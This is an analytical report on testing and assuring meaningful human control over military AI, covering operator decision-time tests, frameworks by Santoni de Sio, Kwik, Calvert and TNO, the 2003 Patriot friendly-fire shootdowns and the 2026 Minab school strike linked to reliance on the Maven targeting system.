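Cummings certifies the human choice of target and the machine's performance in separate steps. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, want to test people and machine as a single system. They object that many military designs assume a person will correct the machine's errors, but testers rarely check this assumption effectively. They add that testers often ignore cases where a person overrules a machine that was right.

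They illustrate the point with two systems. In one, the AI is 95% reliable but its users struggle to correct the remaining errors. In the other, the AI is only 90% reliable but works better with its users, so the system may be more reliable in practice. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the first AI makes 50 mistakes and its users, confused by the display, correct 5, leaving 45. The second AI makes 100 mistakes and its users correct 70, leaving 30. But if the second system's users also overrule the AI in 20 cases where it was right, that system's total rises to 50 errors, more than the first system's 45. A report on the software alone would include the 95% and 90% figures but not the users' effect on the number of errors.

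In the same paper, Boardman argues that testing should also cover the users' training and their mental picture of how the system works. An assurance team would then test a crew and its equipment together, and could not assume that the result holds for a crew with different training.

The paper records a session at an international conference on military AI in Seoul, where the organisers asked the audience what human-centred testing is. More than half agreed that it means testing AI systems with human operators, in their intended context, before use. Yet more people rejected than accepted the statement that it involves measuring human performance, although it is hard to see how anyone could test a system with its operators without doing so. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one session and only a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, but it suggests that officials could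 endorse "human-centred testing" and mean rather different things by it. Participants also listed definitions among the things they did not want to spend time on.

Helmer and colleagues also complain that testing with people traditionally comes late in development, when changes are difficult. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to start on paper. An analyst draws one observe-orient-decide-act loop for the person and another for the machine, then marks every point where one passes information to the other. For each exchange, the analyst lists how it could fail and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

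The analysts' worked example is a fictional AI system that advises air traffic controllers on where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. A real incident in December 2023 inspired it. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy and complex workload missed a chance to land it sooner. One failure they list is advice that the controller can't understand quickly enough. Tracing it forward, they find that the controller may start ignoring the advice, or may accept it without understanding it. Tracing it back, they find that the cause could be data unlike what the system was designed for, or a recommended sequence that keeps changing with small changes in the input.

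The same analysis would be useful for the missile defence. If the software wavered between "missile" and "aircraft", the operator might have to start again at each change, and the 9 seconds would run out. Average figures for the software's accuracy could easily hide this. An analyst could spot the problem before anyone built a display, when fixing it would take little work. But the method only lists risks and doesn't set a pass mark. Larwood and colleagues also present their example as an illustration, so it doesn't show that the method finds failures which other analyses miss.

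Other recent guidance is moving in the same direction. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, has a framework that rates the readiness of both the people and the technology, then evaluates their combined performance in critical scenarios. AutoPractices, a project at the University of Southern Denmark, published a toolkit in January 2026 for strengthening human agency in military AI. The toolkit has a testing stage, followed immediately by a separate stage for training people and integrating them with the system. A team that took the stages strictly in order could finish testing the technology before considering the crew, though this is presumably unintended.

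### What agreed terms would fix

Suppose the three allies settle their differences by agreeing that 95% of operators must be able to decide in time, that timing starts when the alert appears, and that operators need six weeks of training. They buy the radar that detects missiles at 4.5 km, and the system passes.

With a shared vocabulary, the manufacturer would have known the target from the start, and one set of trials could serve all three countries. It would also prevent misunderstandings about the tests. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives the example of "red-teaming", which in AI has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating its safeguards. The nearest equivalent in traditional TEVV, the testing and evaluation of defence systems, is boundary or stress testing, which uses extreme inputs to look for unknown ways a system can fail.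 A contractor who reports that the software "passed red-teaming" could have done either kind of test.

Disputed definitions do block assurance verdicts and the exchange of verdicts between allies, but they are a much less convincing explanation for why evidence on human control is scarce. Testers could have measured the decision times before anyone agreed on a threshold. Even if the allies agreed on every term, they would have trouble showing that the 95% figure is true, and more trouble showing that it will stay true.

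### Too few people to test

Helmer and colleagues estimate that a test team can recruit, at best, tens of participants for most systems. Software for classifying radar tracks can process a million recorded tracks, but human operators would tire before finishing that many.

To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of operators can decide in time, a team needs to test 59 randomly chosen operators, and all of them must succeed. If one fails, the team needs 93 in total, with no other failures. If it can find only 20 and all of them succeed, it can claim with the same confidence that at least 86% of operators can decide in time. Testing each person ten times helps less than it seems to, because one person's attempts tend to be similar. The team would also have to repeat much of the testing for night watches, bad weather and simultaneous attacks.

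Simulated test environments make trials cheaper, but they still need human participants. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, describes environments that range from search-and-rescue missions in the video game *Minecraft* to a simulated control station for remotely piloted aircraft. Replacing the participants with a computer model of an operator would remove the limit on numbers. Helmer and colleagues would very much like such a model, but they report that nobody can yet build a validated one.

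### Open environments and systems that learn

The allies tested their system against missiles flying at 250 metres per second. If an enemy introduces one that flies at 350, the engagement lasts 10 seconds and the operator has 7 seconds to decide. Assuming the same curve shape as before, the share of operators who can decide in time falls from 95% to about 76%, so the certificate is out of date even though the definition of control is still as clear as it was.

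This change is easy to describe, and a careful team could have calculated its effect in advance. Unfamiliar situations are harder to anticipate, because nobody at a test range can list everything that might fly near a warship over thirty years. Designers specify an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they intend a system to work, and the evidence in an assurance case holds only within it. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the user when the system nears the edge of its envelope, or designing in a safety margin, but they admit that the edge may be difficult to detect. They call validating such envelopes an open research question.

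Software that changes after delivery causes a similar problem. Suppose engineers retrain the classifier to recognise the new missile, and classification now takes 5 seconds instead of 3. Against the old missile, the operator's time falls from 11 seconds to 9, and the system drops back to 89%. If the retraining improved accuracy, a team that checked only accuracy would have approved it. Boardman sensibly advises reassessing quickly in the field, but a ship at sea doesn't have 59 spare operators for a new test.

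Helmer thinks AI does not change the purpose of testing. Older systems also met surprises and had users who misread them, and AI makes these problems worse. This suggests that assurance does not have to wait for a new theory of control. But he also thinks the community has fundamental gaps in predicting human behaviour, even with simple systems.

### Users who adapt

The crews in the trials knew that missiles were coming. On patrol, the same crews may see two hundred alerts in six months, all caused by birds, fishing boats or faults. Some operators will learn to ignore the alerts. Others, whose system has never been wrong, may learn to approve whatever it recommends. Larwood and colleagues call the first habit disuse and the second misuse, and the same confusing display can lead to either.

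A two-week acceptance test is unlikely to show which habit will develop. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the same criticism of conventional AI benchmarks, which are poor at capturing human factors, and recommends scenarios that allow for behaviour that appears only with sustained use. The paper is about AI in general, but a long warship patrol is a good example of sustained use.

Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in what they accept. This would take little extra work because the system already records each decision, but the records would be hard to interpret. An operator who has cancelled nothing for three months may have stopped paying attention, or the system may have been right every time. To find out which, the navy could occasionally insert a false track during exercises, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans to test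 whether screeners are paying attention. Each test would provide evidence about one crew in one month, and assurance of human control may have to consist largely of such evidence.

### Control lost between connected systems

Suppose two of the ships sail together and, to save staff, route the alerts from both defence systems to one operator. Each system has a valid certificate and leaves 11 seconds for a decision. Two missiles arrive at once. An operator who takes the median 5 seconds to decide on each finishes with 1 second to spare. An operator who takes 6 seconds on each runs out of time on the second missile, despite comfortably meeting the standard of either certificate.

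The problem here comes from the test team's assumption that each system would have its own operator, not from a misused word. That assumption stopped being true when somebody connected the ships. Boardman and McNeish therefore want a new assessment whenever separate systems become part of a larger one, followed by monitoring for behaviour that none of them shows alone.

Common terms would help more with this obstacle than with the others. With a shared definition of decision time, the allies could write a requirement for the combination, such as that no operator may receive a second alert within 11 seconds of the first. But someone has to be responsible for that requirement and pay for testing it. Each navy's programme office is responsible only for its own ship, and the combination may exist only for the length of an exercise.

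### Evidence that allies won't share

The researchers in Seoul did not expect nations to test in the same way. Manoj Harjani, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thought complete interoperability was unrealistic and recommended building on the most widely accepted standards. He also warned that countries may judge a testing standard by who helped write it. Adam Hepworth, an Australian Army officer, proposed sharing data on AI performance to build confidence between countries. For the three allies, that would mean exchanging decision times and trial conditions as well as certificates.

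Secrecy makes it harder to verify human control. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* says that corporate secrecy shields the developers of AI while military classification shields its use. A manufacturer may refuse to disclose how it trained the classifier, and a navy may classify the results of its trials. The navy has a sound reason for doing so. To check the certificate, an ally needs results such as a table showing that one operator in twenty needs more than 11 seconds, but an enemy could use the same table to work out how fast a missile has to fly to leave operators too little time.

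## Research methods for measuring human control

Decision times are convenient evidence of human control, but they show only whether an operator had enough time to act. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have proposed broader methods, which variously examine the machine's behaviour, the knowledge of the person who launches it, the organisations around it, or the experience of the soldiers who work with it. These researchers all use the phrase "meaningful human control", but a system can do well under one method and badly under another.

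### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to avoid responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Several later researchers have built on the two conditions.

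Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. Roughly, the process that leads to an action must be able to respond to good reasons for acting differently, and it must be the person's own. Someone on a powerful drug may fail the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, so they apply both tests to the people and the machine together.

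Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Suppose a commander wants a drone to hold fire if children are present. The drone must detect any children present, avoid false detections, and hold fire when it detects them. If the commander's reasons change, the drone's behaviour must change too.

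High accuracy is not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection would have revealed little wrong, but one photograph of a husky in snow would have exposed the fault.

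Evidence for tracking therefore has to come from what-if tests. A team could stage the same attack with and without children nearby and check that the drone's decision changes. The team could then vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the weather, and check that the decision stays the same. It could also change the commander's instructions, for example by adding ambulances to the list of things to spare, and check whether the drone's decisions follow the new instructions.

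The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who helped to design or use the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

One of the paper's examples shows why a single person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. A weapon's programmers know its limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they meet both parts, but no one person does, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. An organisation chart that named a responsible commander would not reveal this problem.

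An assessor could gather evidence for tracing by asking the commander to predict what the drone will do in twenty situations and comparing the answers with trial results. Finding out whether the commander feels responsible is harder, because officers know what answer their superiors expect. A signed acceptance of responsibility is weak evidence, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that even a strict legal duty may not be enough if the commander doesn't see the system's actions as their own. The two writers would look for sufficient training and experience.

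The two conditions don't test whether an attack is lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider both satisfied when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. The NATO exploratory team, by contrast, linked meaningful control to legal and ethical obligations. A report that a weapon is under meaningful human control could therefore reassure a NATO reader more than it should.

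### Kwik's five elements

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) starts from the political and legal debate instead of a theory of responsibility. Kwik, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, collected statements that governments, campaigners, international organisations and academics made between 2013 and 2021 about what meaningful human control requires. Amanda Musco Eklund had earlier sorted such statements into six categories. Kwik revised these into five elements and put them in the order they arise when a commander plans an attack. The right-hand column lists evidence that an assessor could look for.

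| Element | What it means | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The commander understands the weapon, the place where it will operate, and how each will affect the other | Training results, recent intelligence on the area |
| Weaponeering | The commander decides whether to use this weapon at all | A record of the alternatives and the reasons for the choice |
| Context control | The commander limits the weapon's targets, area or time, closes off the area, or keeps a live link to the weapon | The mission order, and tests that the weapon obeys it |
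| Predictability | The commander can foresee the likely effects | Predictions compared with results |
| Accountability | Others can fairly hold the commander responsible | The evidence for the other four elements |

The first three elements are things a commander does or knows, and the last two mostly follow from them. A commander who understands the weapon and the area, and sets suitable limits, can predict roughly what will happen. If the commander then makes a reckless choice, it is fair to blame them for the result, even though the weapon picked the target. This is Kwik's answer to people who fear that nobody will be accountable for what autonomous weapons do.

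The method is easier to use because armed forces already produce much of the evidence when they plan attacks. But the records only show what information a commander received, not how much of it the commander understood.

Kwik also allows one element to compensate for another. A commander with a poor grasp of the software can make up for it with much tighter limits, such as letting the weapon operate for only ten minutes over open sea. This is sensible only up to a point, because a commander who doesn't understand the weapon may not know which limits it needs. Kwik has argued elsewhere that software can be too opaque for any lawful use. A peer reviewer who praised Kwik's article thought it might underestimate the "black box" aspect of AI. If nobody can explain the software's decisions, training can't give a commander the awareness that the other elements depend on.

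The sources disagree directly about only one part of the scheme, the live link. Some consider it essential that a person can intervene during the attack, while others deny that the law requires this. Kwik includes the link but leaves the dispute open, so two assessors could apply the scheme correctly to a weapon without a radio and reach opposite verdicts. Kwik also doesn't specify how much transparency or intelligence is enough. Because the study gave every statement equal weight, regardless of who made it, the five elements reflect what participants in the debate have asked for and are not evidence of which measures prevent wrongful attacks.

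### Calvert's principles and framework

By 2025, several versions of meaningful human control were in use, and Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to bring them together. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, compared five related concepts, and derived nine principles. Two of these are tracking and tracing. The others are to:

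- distinguish people close to the system, such as its user, from more distant ones, such as regulators
- consider the whole system and its parts, including the organisations around it
- use the concept both to design systems and to evaluate them
- keep improving the machine and the people after deployment
- involve a broad range of stakeholders
- make clear how people and machine share control
- provide a backup in case something fails.

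Calvert's framework maps three layers. The inner layer contains the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The middle layer contains the designers, the people who train users, and the system's operating environment. The outer layer contains government, regulators and wider society. An assessor identifies who can influence the system, what they know, and how their changes reach the machine.

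Such a map can help assessors find problems they would miss if they assessed only the commander. Suppose a contractor updates a drone's software overnight. The commander trained on the old version and may now predict the drone's behaviour badly. An assessor who had included the contractor on the map would know to ask how commanders learn about updates.

Calvert criticises Kwik for concentrating on the operator and leaving out the many other people who influence a weapon. The criticism is partly fair, though Kwik deliberately considered only the operational phase. But Calvert's paper, which was written to align different uses of one term, blurs two others. Kwik's central figure is the "Deployer", who decides to use the weapon. The "Operator" supervises it over a live link, if anyone does.

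The map doesn't measure control, so Calvert points to earlier work with colleagues on automated driving. That work estimates how far each person who might influence the car can exert meaningful control, and turns the result into a score for tracing. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to measure, because somebody must first define the human reasons that the system should follow. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, tries to provide a basis for design requirements based on tracking, using the example of cars that a person or a computer can drive.

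Calvert also describes Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal to write if-then rules for weapons. The "if" part states the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its task, and the "then" part states the human control required. A rule might allow a weapon to defend a ship at sea within preset limits, but require a person to approve each attack in a town. Testers could check compliance fairly easily, because the people writing the rule would already have made the hard decisions about how much control each situation needs.

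### TNO's trial with soldiers

TNO, a Dutch applied research institute, has studied the people who would have to work with these systems. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) hold that people must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may carry out such a decision but not make one. The researchers concede that the boundary between the two is unclear, and that experts would have to judge where a particular machine falls.

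They propose three measures for laboratory trials:

- *Experienced control* is how far people feel in control, which researchers can find out through questionnaires and interviews.
- *Moral ability* is whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decisions and understand their moral implications.
- *Values evaluation* is whether the team's behaviour matched its members' values, for example by asking them afterwards whether its decisions were ethically appropriate.

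These measures can conflict. If a crew feels fully in control because its display leaves out something important, experienced control would be high and moral ability low. People may also approve of a rash decision because it happened to turn out well, so answers given in hindsight need to be interpreted with caution.

The researchers tried out parts of this approach with eight soldiers in virtual reality. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a fictional town where an explosion had damaged a residential building. One team had to rescue victims, and another had to covertly gather intelligence on possible attackers. Each team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. The scenario included robots that were out of sight, searching a house, helping to assess casualties, or cut off from communications.

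Several soldiers considered human control important but didn't want to have to approve many of the robots' activities, because this would add to their workload. They also felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. In response, the researchers added design requirements to limit communication and show the robots' locations and activities. A week later, the soldiers discussed the values involved. One said that care should always come before speed. Another argued that if they had wanted to keep their own troops out of danger, it might have been better to stay at home.

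These remarks are useful to a designer, but the trial produced no scores and did not compare designs. So it doesn't show whether soldiers who feel in control make better decisions, which an assurance team would need to know before relying on a questionnaire.

### Twelve experts and 156 distinctions

Between March and May 2024, researchers from TNO and two Australian institutions investigated whether experts think about control in the same terms. They interviewed twelve people for about two hours each: four from human factors, four from engineering and AI, three from philosophy and one from the military. Each expert considered eight systems, including an ordinary car, the Reaper drone, an anti-radar munition and a fictional AI agent that spreads propaganda.

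The interviewer presented three systems at a time and asked how two of them were alike, and different from the third, in terms of control. An expert might answer that people control two of them before launch and the third continuously. When the expert ran out of distinctions, they rated all eight systems on each distinction from 1 to 5. Psychologists call this technique a repertory grid. It lets people use their own concepts but still produces numbers that researchers can compare.

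The experts came up with 156 distinctions. The researchers combined those that seemed to mean the same thing and found 17 that at least two experts had mentioned. The most frequent were autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control, and whether the system was physical or virtual. No distinction appeared in all twelve interviews. The average overlap between two experts was 0.18, on a scale from 0 (no shared distinctions) to 1 (identical sets).

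This low figure doesn't prove that the experts misunderstood one another. They could mention any difference that came to mind, so someone who never mentioned destructiveness may still have understood it the same way as everyone else. The researchers also had no comparable study to show whether 0.18 is unusually low.

The ratings are better evidence of confusion, because experts who used similar distinctions still rated the same systems quite differently, especially on trust, training, moral sensitivity and whether the machine was a member of the team. Some of this variation may be due to the researchers' manual grouping.

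The interviewers also asked everyone to rate how morally permissible each system was, and opinions varied widely. Several experts said they needed more information, such as how the algorithm had been tested and exactly where the system would operate. A shared vocabulary would not have given them this information, so at least some of their disagreement came from missing facts, which testing could provide.

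### One drone patrol, two verdicts

The methods can give different results for the same patrol. Suppose a drone flies along five kilometres of road at night, without radio contact, looking for trucks that carry rocket launchers. It is allowed to attack them, but rules set in advance require it to hold fire if a civilian vehicle is within 100 metres.

In the first version, the commander knows that the drone detects vehicles by the heat of their engines and so overlooks a parked bus whose engine has gone cold. Soldiers closed the road to civilians at noon, and the commander has limited the patrol to two hours. All of Kwik's elements are present, unless the assessor requires a live link. The commander also satisfies the tracing condition by understanding the drone and accepting responsibility for it.

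It is less clear whether the drone meets the tracking condition. If a bus broke down before noon and nobody reported it, the drone would attack a truck right next to it, which is what the commander wanted to prevent. A tester who included a cold bus in the trials would fail the drone. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can keep control by changing the environment, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes. Closing the road might count as such a change. The result depends on whether the tester thinks a bus on a closed road is likely enough to matter.

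In the second version, a better drone recognises buses whether their engines are hot or cold. An engineering officer at headquarters has tested it thoroughly, set its limits, and accepts responsibility for what it does. But the lieutenant who decides each night whether to launch it is newly arrived, has had no training on it, and doesn't check who is using the road.

| | First patrol | Second patrol |
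|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Fails if the trials include a cold bus | Passes |
| Tracing | Passes because of the commander | Passes because of the engineering officer |
| Kwik's elements | Pass, if no live link is necessary | Fail, because the lieutenant lacks awareness |

On the second patrol, the two methods lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. Tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, whereas Kwik places the duty on whoever decides to deploy the weapon, and the lieutenant can't make that decision properly. TNO's questionnaire might add to the confusion, since a lieutenant whose drone has always come back safely may report feeling completely in control.

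A sensible assurance team would use both methods. The trial with a cold bus would reveal the first drone's flaw, and a short test of the lieutenant's knowledge would reveal the problem with the second patrol. The team could then ask for a better sensor or more training without first deciding which method defines meaningful human control.

### The moral judgement behind a score

Suppose the team stages 200 encounters in which a bus is close to a target, and the second drone holds fire in 192 of them (96%). It is still unclear whether the drone satisfies the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody may have to set a "reasonable threshold" for reliability, and add that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the relevant norms. One country might accept 96% because its pilots do worse, while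 another might refuse to delegate the decision at that rate. More trials would make the figure more precise but would not settle this disagreement.

Critics of scoring object that a number makes a moral judgement look like a technical result. The objection is strongest when a team combines several measures. Suppose the lieutenant correctly predicts the drone's behaviour in 12 of 20 situations, or 60%, and the drone's own result is 96%. If the team weights the two results equally, the patrol scores 78. If it gives the drone's result three times the weight, the patrol scores 87. With a pass mark of 80, the choice of weights determines whether the patrol passes. Choosing the weights means deciding how much the lieutenant's ignorance matters, but a minister who sees only the final score would not know that anyone had made this decision.

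The best reply is for the allies to share each of these measures separately and for each country to set its own thresholds, as they could with decision times. One country could then reject the drone, and another could accept it provided the lieutenant gets more training.

The measurements still involve some moral judgement, because somebody has to choose the test cases. Two hundred encounters with buses, for example, provide no evidence about encounters with people on foot. Each ally could add the cases that worry it most to a common list, although the trials would then take longer and cost more.

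Some measures are also easier to share than others. Decision times and the lieutenant's test result both depend on training. The values evaluation is the hardest to share, because a Dutch soldier who accepts more danger to protect civilians may approve of a decision that a soldier from another country would condemn.

Governments may also be reluctant to state their thresholds. A ministry that accepts 96% accepts that the drone will fire in 8 of every 200 such encounters with a bus nearby. Officials may find that harder to defend in public than a promise of "sufficient" control, even if the drone makes fewer mistakes than the pilots it replaces.

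## Incidents in which a human could decide: Patriot and AI-supported targeting

During the Iraq war of 2003, American air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them over Kuwait, although they could have held their fire. In Iran in 2026, American missiles reportedly hit a school that AI-supported software had recommended as a military target, and an officer presumably had the authority to reject the recommendation. In both cases people had the formal power to decide, but it is much less clear that they had control.

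### How a Patriot crew came to fire on a Tornado

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and destroys them with ground-launched missiles. Patriot's job in the 2003 war was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary. The system had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars much as the Harpy does.

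Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, two RAF Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. One, ZG710, had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

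The board of inquiry named eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The other factors were the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the planning of air routes, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

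The board called one of these factors "autonomous Patriot battery operation", meaning that the crew was working without direct links to its headquarters. The crew launched the missile, but a reader today would probably take FlightGlobal's (2004) report that the system was "operating in autonomous mode" to mean that it fired by itself. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a psychologist who worked on the system, in an account published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). The British summary doesn't name the mode in use that night. The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. That description is compatible with the crew launching the missile if the software tracked and classified the object and left only the launch to the crew.

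On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had apparently mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its classified report and admitted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

Patriot's friendly-fire record looks much worse as a share of engagements than as a share of coalition flights. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets, the other nine being Iraqi missiles. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by this much, even rare software errors are dangerous. If the software mislabelled only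 one flight in 4,500, crews would see about nine false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every symbol would be wrong half the time. Trusting the system therefore makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but not when most of what is in the air is friendly aircraft.

### The crew's control on six dimensions

The NATO exploratory team's six dimensions of human control help to locate what the Tornado's attackers lacked.

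The crew had *freedom of choice* in the sense that they could fire or wait. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and engage early, and waiting would have risked their own lives if the missile had been real. They had considerable *ability to affect the system* at the last step, when they launched the interceptor, but little before then, because somebody else had programmed the criteria that put the wrong symbol on their screen.

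The crew did rather well on *time*. They had a minute, several times what the operator had in the invented warship example, and would easily have passed a test of decision times. The board thought that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had enough time to decide, but they didn't know that waiting would probably change the classification.

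Their *understanding of the situation* was wrong, because they believed a missile was coming at them. The board thought a better view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. Training was a problem as well as missing equipment. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing which found that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

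The evidence on *understanding of the system* is less direct. The crew had been trained on generic threats but not on how to identify false alarms, so they had little reason to doubt the symbol. The British summary doesn't record whether they knew how broad the criteria were. The gap in their training also limited their *ability to predict behaviour*. To foresee this mistake, they would have had to know that an aircraft descending to land without a working IFF could look like a missile attacking their radar.

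A test team that checked the launch controls and timed the crew would therefore have reported good human control. The weaknesses were in the crew's knowledge, and most came from decisions other people had made weeks or years earlier.

### What two familiar phrases would have made of it

Under Human Rights Watch's definitions, the crew was in the loop because a human gave the command to fire the missile. Someone who started from the Defense Science Board's description of the protocol as "largely automatic" might instead say the crew was on the loop, supervising a process that ran by itself. Both labels are defensible, but using them would not have prompted anyone to ask where the battery's communications equipment was.

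The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from 2012, so it can be applied to 2003 only in hindsight. An official could argue that the crew met it because they were fully trained, had a minute to think and obeyed their rules of engagement. Another could answer that judgment based on false information isn't appropriate. The Defense Science Board came close to the second view when it called for a protocol with "more operator oversight and control of major system actions", though it didn't specify how much more.

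The directive's demand for realistic tests would have been more useful than its central phrase. Testers could have flown friendly aircraft with broken IFF towards a battery and counted how many the crew spared. But tests help only if somebody acts on the results. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The armed forces had this evidence before the war, and no dispute over definitions had kept them from collecting it.

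### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, the anthropologist who coined the term "moral crumple zone", argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that an operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little power over it. She argued that this can protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

The Patriot crew could easily have been given this role, because they were the last people to act and the only ones who could have stopped the launch. The official British account did not give it to them. The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", and the inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules. Press coverage was less careful. The Register quoted a description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", although the inquiry had called the crew fully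 trained and their instructors had taught them to rely on the technology.

Adding human control can make a crumple zone worse. If, after the Tornado's loss, the Army had required a senior officer to approve every launch but had given that officer the same screen and no link to headquarters, the officer would have been no better at recognising a Tornado and would only have been one more person to blame.

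### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children.

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in those first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify and rank possible targets. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (November 2026), a US Air Force officer describes Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as "an additional reasoning layer" within Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026),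 a commentary that cites Reuters, reports that American forces carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them.

The armed forces have good reasons to value this software. According to The Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. Faster intelligence makes aircrews safer and probably gives them more control over their situation.

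The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. According to Airwars, as of June the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. But in March, Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report* that the Pentagon had found an American "targeting error". A US official also told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school.

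Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises the fullest account of what went wrong, a September Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. But by 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base next door, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. The note never reached the people who planned the strike. The old record went into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output included the site as a recommended target for the first day.

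According to these officials, some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, and some expected it to flag stale or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. The software had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for further checks. Central Command's group for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

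These are press reports of what anonymous officials said about a document the public can't read. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported much the same failures a day after Bloomberg, citing Pentagon investigators, so it is probably not independent confirmation. A UN fact-finding mission, which Torpey quotes, separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because it "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

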